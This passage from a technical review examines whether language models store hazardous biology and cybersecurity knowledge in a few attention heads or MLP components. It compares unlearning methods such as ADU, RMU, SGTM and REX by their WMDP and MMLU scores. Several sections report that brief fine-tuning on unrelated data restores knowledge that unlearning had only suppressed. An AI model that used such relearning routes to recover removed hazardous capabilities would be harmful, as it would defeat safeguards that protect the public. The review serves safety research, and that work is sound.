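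Updating a tenth of the modules works about as well as updating all of them, with differences mostly around a point, which is within sampling error. But this is weak evidence that hazardous knowledge is in the chosen tenth. Bao and colleagues report no comparison with a random tenth on WMDP, and a random tenth might also have been enough, especially since they used learning rates three to four times higher for the partial updates. If the method had isolated hazardous knowledge, we would also expect it to preserve MMLU scores, but they fell by 9 to 17 points, almost as much as with full updates.

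A tenth of Zephyr-7B's heads would be about 100, and the method also changes MLP filters. In experiments on BERT, a small language model from 2018, Bao and colleagues tried updating heads alone and filters alone. With one family of methods, updating heads alone worked worst. With methods based on fine-tuning, it worked better than updating filters alone when only 10% to 30% of the modules could change, but worse when at least half could. The researchers also found no single layer especially important for unlearning.

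### Cutting the paths to sensitive words

The best evidence that attention carries hazardous content comes from Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Is Not Just Erasing*. Their method, Attention Decoupling Unlearning (ADU), tries to stop a model from looking back at sensitive words at the moments when it needs them, while leaving the words themselves alone. It begins by measuring how far back each head looks. With $A_{ts}$ for the attention weight from position $t$ to an earlier position $s$, and $R_x$ for the positions in the second part of a text $x$, the head's average backward distance is

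$$d_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|R_x|}\sum_{t \in R_x}\sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\,(t-s)\right]$$

A head that puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on a token 50 places back has an average distance of 5.9 tokens. ADU labels the 30% of heads with the longest distances "global" and the 30% with the shortest "local". In Llama-3.1-8B, each group has about 307 heads.

ADU then uses the two groups to find paths through each text in the forget set. It looks for positions where the local heads suddenly shift how far back they attend, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model is about to move to a new piece of content. It also looks for "anchors", earlier sensitive words to which the global heads keep returning. A path runs from one of these positions to an anchor through one global head. If $\mathcal{P}(x)$ is the set of paths in a text, the quantity to reduce is the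 average attention along them,

$$\mathrm{PM}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}(x)|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{P}(x)} A_e(x)$$

Training lowers this average on the forget set while keeping the model good at predicting the retain set and the local heads' attention close to its original pattern. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes small added matrices, called adapters, in every layer that contains a global head. The table gives the results in per cent.

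| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 71.86 → 27.32 | 76.07 → 29.40 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 45.37 → 27.97 | 50.98 → 29.12 |
| MMLU | 68.16 → 62.84 | 75.18 → 70.91 |
| Mathematics | 67.83 → 58.82 | 79.25 → 73.28 |

Scores on both hazardous subjects fall nearly to chance, while MMLU drops by 4 to 5 points and mathematics by 6 to 9. In the same comparison, RMU left Llama's biology score at 39.55 and lowered MMLU to 53.43. Li and colleagues reported a far smaller loss of general knowledge for RMU on other models, so this comparison may not have used RMU's best settings.

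### How much of the forgetting passes through those paths?

Training could lower WMDP scores in many ways, so the reduced attention along the chosen paths might be only a side effect. To test this, Chen and colleagues directly changed the paths' contributions, where a contribution is the path's attention weight multiplied by the value vector at the anchor. They removed the chosen paths' contributions from the original model. In the trained model, they replaced the altered contributions with the original model's and let all later layers recompute. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random paths. The WMDP column shows the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

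| Model | Change to the paths | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 58.62 | 68.16 |
| Original | Chosen paths removed | 36.37 | 67.58 |
| Original | Random paths removed | 57.09 | 67.52 |
| Trained | None | 27.65 | 62.84 |
| Trained | Chosen paths restored | 47.23 | 63.37 |
| Trained | Random paths restored | 28.82 | 61.64 |

ADU lowers the average by 30.97 points in total. As shares of that fall, the drop from removing the chosen paths and the recovery from restoring them are

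$$\frac{58.62 - 36.37}{30.97} \approx 72\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{47.23 - 27.65}{30.97} \approx 63\%$$

The original model therefore relies heavily on these paths, and restoring them in the trained model undoes most of the forgetting. This is much stronger evidence than a heatmap or a drop in score after ablation alone, because restoring the paths also raises the score. The remaining 37% of the forgetting must come from other changes in the model or from their interaction with these paths.

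The control with random paths is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues chose anchors because they attract persistent attention, while most random pairs of tokens have almost no attention between them. Removing or restoring random paths therefore changes much less of the model's computation. Paths with equally strong attention to harmless words would be a fairer control. The effect on MMLU may also be small because few words in its questions count as sensitive, which would leave few paths to remove or restore.

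### Is 30% of the heads a bottleneck?

ADU chooses 307 of 1,024 heads, which is too many to be a bottleneck in the ordinary sense. It also ranks heads by how far back they attend, not by any link to hazard, so a forget set about medieval poetry would involve much the same kind of heads. ADU's focus on hazardous content comes from the words it marks as sensitive.

Chen and colleagues also tried ADU with random heads in place of the global ones. Training without path suppression lowered the WMDP average from 58.62 to 47.79. Suppressing paths through the global heads lowered it by a further 20.1 points, and suppressing paths through random heads lowered it by a further 13.0. Random heads therefore gave about two thirds of the further reduction that global heads did, but they also lowered MMLU by 3.6 points more.

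Long-range heads matter more than others, as we would expect if they bring in information from distant words. But if hazardous content had to pass through a few particular heads, most random selections would miss some of them and do far worse. ADU fits better with the view that attention as a whole is the route for recalled facts, with many heads sharing the work.

### Why one head may be the wrong unit

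None of these studies shows that a single head is necessary specifically for hazardous knowledge. One reason may be that heads don't specialize neatly by subject. In the searches on Llama-3.1-8B, head 14 in the last layer was among the top five for biology, cybersecurity and arithmetic. These subjects have little in common except that the model has to produce a short answer, and a head in the last layer is well placed to help with that. Disabling this head to remove knowledge of pathogens would also interfere with arithmetic.

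If a head has several functions, the right unit could be smaller than a whole head. ADU works with one head's attention between two particular tokens, so it can weaken the head's link to a sensitive word and leave it free to do other things. Single coordinates of a head's output are less promising. In Qwen3-8B, Kadir and colleagues got an almost perfect signal from the one head that survived the filter, but the best of that head's 128 coordinates did little better than chance.

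The right unit could also be larger than a single head. Bair and colleagues sometimes found that several heads for one skill shared the same key and value matrices. In Llama-3.2-1B, three of the top five arithmetic heads were in one such group in layer 11.

Backup heads are a harder problem because they can keep the search from finding a bottleneck. Suppose two heads both carry a hazardous fact and either is enough. With 2% of heads off in each run, the chance that a run removes both is 1 in 2,500, or about 4% over 100 runs. In the other runs, removing one of the two would have no effect, so the regression would give both heads a score near zero. Removing heads one after another doesn't solve this either, since a score near zero gives no basis for picking either one. The failure to find important heads for WMDP is therefore good evidence against one dominant head in Llama-3.1-8B, but every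 search that Bair and colleagues ran could have missed a small group of interchangeable heads.

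## Does locating the knowledge make it easier to remove?

Editing the components that store a hazardous fact is one way to stop a model from giving it as an answer, but many other edits can also do this, including edits far from those components. The location of the edit seems to matter more for whether the model starts giving the answer again after further training.

### Editing away from the fact

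Meng and colleagues edited middle MLP layers because causal tracing, averaged over many facts, had identified those layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and used Meng and colleagues' method to edit each one at nine layers. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that such methods usually edit.

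Each edit tried to replace the true answer with a false one. If $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit, the score for the edit is

$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

so 1 means complete success. The average was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits even worked slightly less well on facts with a large tracing effect there (correlation −0.13).

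When nearly every edit succeeds, little variation is left for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues partly met this objection by repeating the analysis with ordinary fine-tuning and with other goals, such as making the true answer less likely without inserting a false one. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

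They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. Causal tracing may correctly show where a model carries a fact as it runs, but that may not be the best place to change the weights to alter the answer.

Hase and colleagues compared MLP layers rather than attention heads, and they judged every edit by the model's output. They would therefore have counted an edit as a success whether it erased a fact or only overrode it.

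### Facts planted in a known place

Causal tracing might also have given the wrong location. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, removed this uncertainty by choosing the location themselves. They worked with two open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, and the 4,000 TOFU questions about invented authors, a tenth of which formed the forget set. They edited only the output vectors of MLP neurons, which they assumed to be the main store of facts. The experiment had three steps:

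1. Train the model on the retain set only. The result is the ideal that unlearning should reproduce.
2. Pick a random 10% of the output vectors and train the model on the forget set, changing only those vectors. The new facts must then depend on changes in that region.
3. Unlearn the forget set twice, once by changing only the region from step 2 and once by changing only a different random 10%.

As unlearning proceeds, a model loses more of the forget set and usually some of the retain set. Lee and colleagues plotted what the model kept against what it forgot and measured the area under the curve, so a higher number means a better trade-off. The table gives averages over five runs.

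| Unlearning method | Llama, true region | Llama, other region | OLMo2, true region | OLMo2, other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| Negative preference | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| Direct preference | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers then tried a more direct method, training each region to make every layer's MLP output match the ideal model's. The other region could do this about as well as the true one, so they conclude that the set of parameters that must change is "not strictly determined".

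They also tested three published methods for locating knowledge. Unlearning in the 10% of vectors these methods ranked highest gave a worse trade-off than unlearning in a random 10%.

This is good evidence that targeting the true location gives little advantage immediately after unlearning, at least when the regions are large. In Llama, 10% of the output vectors is about 46,000 vectors with 188 million weights, and the forget set had only 400 questions, so either region had more than enough weights to cancel the other's contribution. Twenty attention heads would have only about 21 million query and output weights of their own, so the result may not apply to a small set of heads.

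### Looking a fact up and reading it out

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit from choosing the right components to edit. In their main task, they changed the sport that a model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes. They compared two ways to choose what to edit in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Output tracing methods, such as causal tracing, rank components by how much they affect the final answer. Fact lookup instead targets the MLP layers that add an athlete's sport to the residual stream. To find these layers, the researchers trained probes to predict the sport from the activations at each layer, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the components each approach selected, with the same number of trainable weights for both.

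The edits based on fact lookup carried over better to new question formats. When Guo and colleagues asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, only these edits reliably produced the new answer, beating the others by more than 40%.

To test relearning, the researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of the forgotten sports after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits based on fact lookup. If these figures are plain accuracies, a model guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so some of the 63% may be luck and the 20% would not be evidence of recovery.

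Probes also showed that the edits based on output tracing changed the answer but left the information in the model. After these edits, a probe could still read the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

The relearning result comes from this one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every player in a single sport, the models easily relearned the original answers regardless of which components had been edited, because the original sport of half the players reveals the answer for the rest. On a more varied set of facts, relearning failed after every kind of edit.

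Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by output tracing made larger changes to the heads and MLP layers that read a fact out than to those that look it up. ALMPU's score also depends on the model's output, so it could favour heads that only read out hazardous facts.

### How both findings can hold

A small calculation shows how the right location can make no difference to a test score and still matter later. Let $m$ be the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, measured in logits, and write

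$$m = s + t$$

where $s$ comes from the components that store the fact and $t$ from the rest of the model. Suppose that $s = 3$ and $t = 0$ at first. An editor can remove the lead by erasing the stored fact, so that $s = 0$, or by training other components to oppose it, so that $t = -3$. A test of the model's answers can't tell these two edits apart.

Suppose both models are then fine-tuned on unrelated text, which removes two thirds of the opposing signal in the second model. Its $t$ rises to −1, its lead returns to 2, and it gives the old answer again. The first model has no stored fact to recover. But editing the right components doesn't guarantee that the fact is erased, because training could also add an opposing signal within the same weights and leave the fact recoverable.

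Lee and colleagues compared trade-offs immediately after unlearning, when the two edits look alike. Guo and colleagues retrained the models, which can reveal the difference between the edits. Guo and colleagues also compared components with different functions, whereas Lee and colleagues compared two random samples of the same kind of vector.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge stored in a known location comes back after removal. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, which included weights in both attention heads and MLP layers. The forget set and the retain set each contained three groups.

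SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, was the best ordinary unlearning method that Boglioni and colleagues tested. Judged by its answers about email addresses, the smaller model forgot nearly as much under SimNPO as under an "oracle" method that changed only the weights holding the forget set. But SimNPO barely targeted those weights. The researchers scored every weight by how it changed and calculated the probability that a weight holding the forget set would outscore one from elsewhere. The probability was 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.915 for the oracle, where 0.5 means no targeting.

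The researchers then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and repeatedly asked for the forgotten ones. The oracle's models leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences. The two methods use different training objectives, so location may not account for the whole difference on email addresses. A control that applied the oracle's objective to the same number of weights elsewhere in the model would isolate the effect of location.

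### Knowledge that returns after unrelated training

Relearning tests on WMDP suggest that most unlearning methods leave much of the hazardous knowledge in the model. Łucki and colleagues recovered much of this knowledge from models edited with RMU by briefly training them on unrelated data. In a larger test, described in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned versions of three recent open models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after this training.

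| Unlearning method | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 → 84.0 | 83.4 → 84.5 | 78.9 → 78.8 |
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| Gradient difference | 81.0 → 82.2 | 66.9 → 83.0 | 28.6 → 77.4 |
| Negative preference | 76.4 → 76.0 | 76.9 → 77.6 | 65.0 → 67.8 |

RMU had lowered Qwen3.5's score by 39 points, and training on new data restored 34 of them. The original model gained less than one point from the same training, so the new data taught it little or no biology. The knowledge must have remained in the edited model. Negative preference optimisation looks stable mainly because it had removed so little.

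Recovery was less complete in cybersecurity, where Qwen3.5 regained 13 of the 30 points it had lost to RMU. The amount and kind of training also matter, since Tian and Zhou's much shorter training on Wikipedia text restored almost nothing.

A low WMDP score straight after unlearning therefore can't show that a method edited the right components. On Gemma 4, gradient difference lowered the score to 28.6%, close to guessing, but nearly all the knowledge was still there. Disabling a set of supposed bottleneck heads could produce the same score and also leave the knowledge in place.

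If a model relearns the knowledge after an edit, the edit may still have targeted the right weights but changed them too little. Relearning tests are most informative when researchers apply the same editing method to the same number of weights in different parts of the model, as Guo and colleagues did.

### Reserving a place before training

Researchers can also choose where a model will store knowledge before it learns it, which avoids having to search for it later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe one version of this approach, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, using biology as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text.

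In every layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. The model has 16 layers, so this comes to 16 heads and 1,024 neurons in total. SGTM treats three kinds of text differently during training:

| Text | Reserved part of the model | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology articles | On | Reserved weights only |
| A random 10% of other articles | Off | All other weights |
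| The remaining 90% | On | All weights |

The method in the second row trains the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set these weights to zero, which removes the heads and neurons together.

They compared the result with leaving biology out of the training data. A weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model, as intended. Its predictions on other subjects were slightly worse, equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less computing power.

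Relearning biology took much longer after SGTM than after RMU. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model did. The RMU model needed 50 steps (about 13 million tokens of biology), and the SGTM model needed 350 (about 92 million). The weakly filtered model took 325 steps and the strictly filtered one 350, so SGTM was about as robust as never training on the articles. Part of this robustness may reflect a slightly weaker model. When the researchers compared SGTM with a weakly filtered model of similar general ability, the two converged later in fine-tuning.

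SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model retained only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. Once the labelled text began to concentrate Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

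The SGTM results show that training can concentrate knowledge of a subject in a small part of a transformer. They don't show how much of that knowledge is in the attention heads, because SGTM deletes heads and neurons together. Shilov and colleagues' models were also too small for a meaningful WMDP test.

Even when knowledge of a subject is concentrated in one place, other subjects may share the same components. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) studied this overlap in six models of the same design, each trained with SGTM for a different share of its training steps, from 0% to 100%. The larger that share, the less a model's internal vectors for biology overlapped with those for other subjects.

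Wybitul and colleagues left the reserved weights in place and applied three ordinary unlearning methods, none of which used information about where the biology knowledge was stored. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the least overlap lost about a quarter as much general performance under two methods, one of them RMU. Under the third, the loss was 1.3 times smaller, but the margins of error overlapped. SGTM changes both where biology knowledge is stored and how much it overlaps with other subjects, so overlap may not be the only cause.

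### Moving knowledge after training

SGTM requires training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues developed a method called REX for models that already contain hazardous knowledge. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Two of the models they studied have 256 experts in each layer, and the third has 128. REX has four steps:

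1. In each layer, copy the eight experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. If $f_i^{\text{haz}}$ and $f_i^{\text{gen}}$ are how often the router picks expert $i$ for the two kinds of text, these are the experts with the largest $f_i^{\text{haz}} - f_i^{\text{gen}}$.
2. Weaken the originals of those eight and train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while general text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Both also train the router, with extra penalties that push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
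3. Delete the new experts.
4. Apply a light version of RMU to the MLPs that remain.

None of these steps changes the attention heads. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. "RMU alone" means the same light version of RMU applied to the original model, and the fine-tuning uses the 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions described above.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
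|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU and fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Same, but with the new experts put back during fine-tuning | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deleting the new experts makes the removal last longer. After fine-tuning, models that had undergone both deletion and RMU scored about 16 points lower than models that had undergone RMU alone. The choice of experts also matters, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen old experts from Intern-S2 left its score almost unchanged, at 78.9%.

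The last row gives the best results, but they require the developer to fine-tune the model with the new experts in place and delete those experts before release. During fine-tuning, new hazardous knowledge tends to collect in these experts. People who download the public model don't have them, so the row above is a better guide to what would happen if they fine-tuned it themselves. In that row, the scores return to between 56% and 65%.

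Jin and colleagues also put the deleted experts back after the RMU step. In Qwen3.5 this raised the score from 32.4% to 80.8%, which they take as evidence that the experts store the hazardous knowledge. The Intern-S2 results suggest this is only partly true. Deleting its experts had lowered the score by 15 points, but putting them back after RMU raised it by 32, so some of the restored knowledge was probably in the remaining weights, where RMU had only suppressed it.

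REX lowered MMLU scores by 4 to 6 points before fine-tuning. Ten biology and health subjects make up only 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop, which suggests that moving the hazardous knowledge also removed much of the related scientific knowledge.

### Does the need to build a location count against bottleneck heads?

If a few components already held a model's hazardous knowledge and little else, a developer could delete them and would not need SGTM or REX. Even when REX deliberately relocated the knowledge, the relocation was incomplete. After Jin and colleagues trained new experts to hold the hazardous biology and then deleted those experts, the models kept between 65% and 84% of their original margin above guessing. This suggests that the knowledge was widely spread, or that the models held several copies of it.

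This doesn't rule out a natural concentration. Neither team searched for bottleneck heads, and REX kept the heads frozen while moving the knowledge. The knowledge that survived deletion could be in old experts, in attention or in both. Even if the experts stored every fact, those facts could still reach the answer through a few heads. Developers might also need these methods because a natural location exists but current tools can't find it.

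REX's routing figures hint that hazardous knowledge is naturally somewhat concentrated, though in MLPs rather than attention heads. Before relocation training, the eight copied experts in each layer received between 17% and 27% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text, compared with 3% to 6% under an even split. But Jin and colleagues chose those experts by comparing research papers with general educational web pages, so the router may have been responding to technical biology of any kind.
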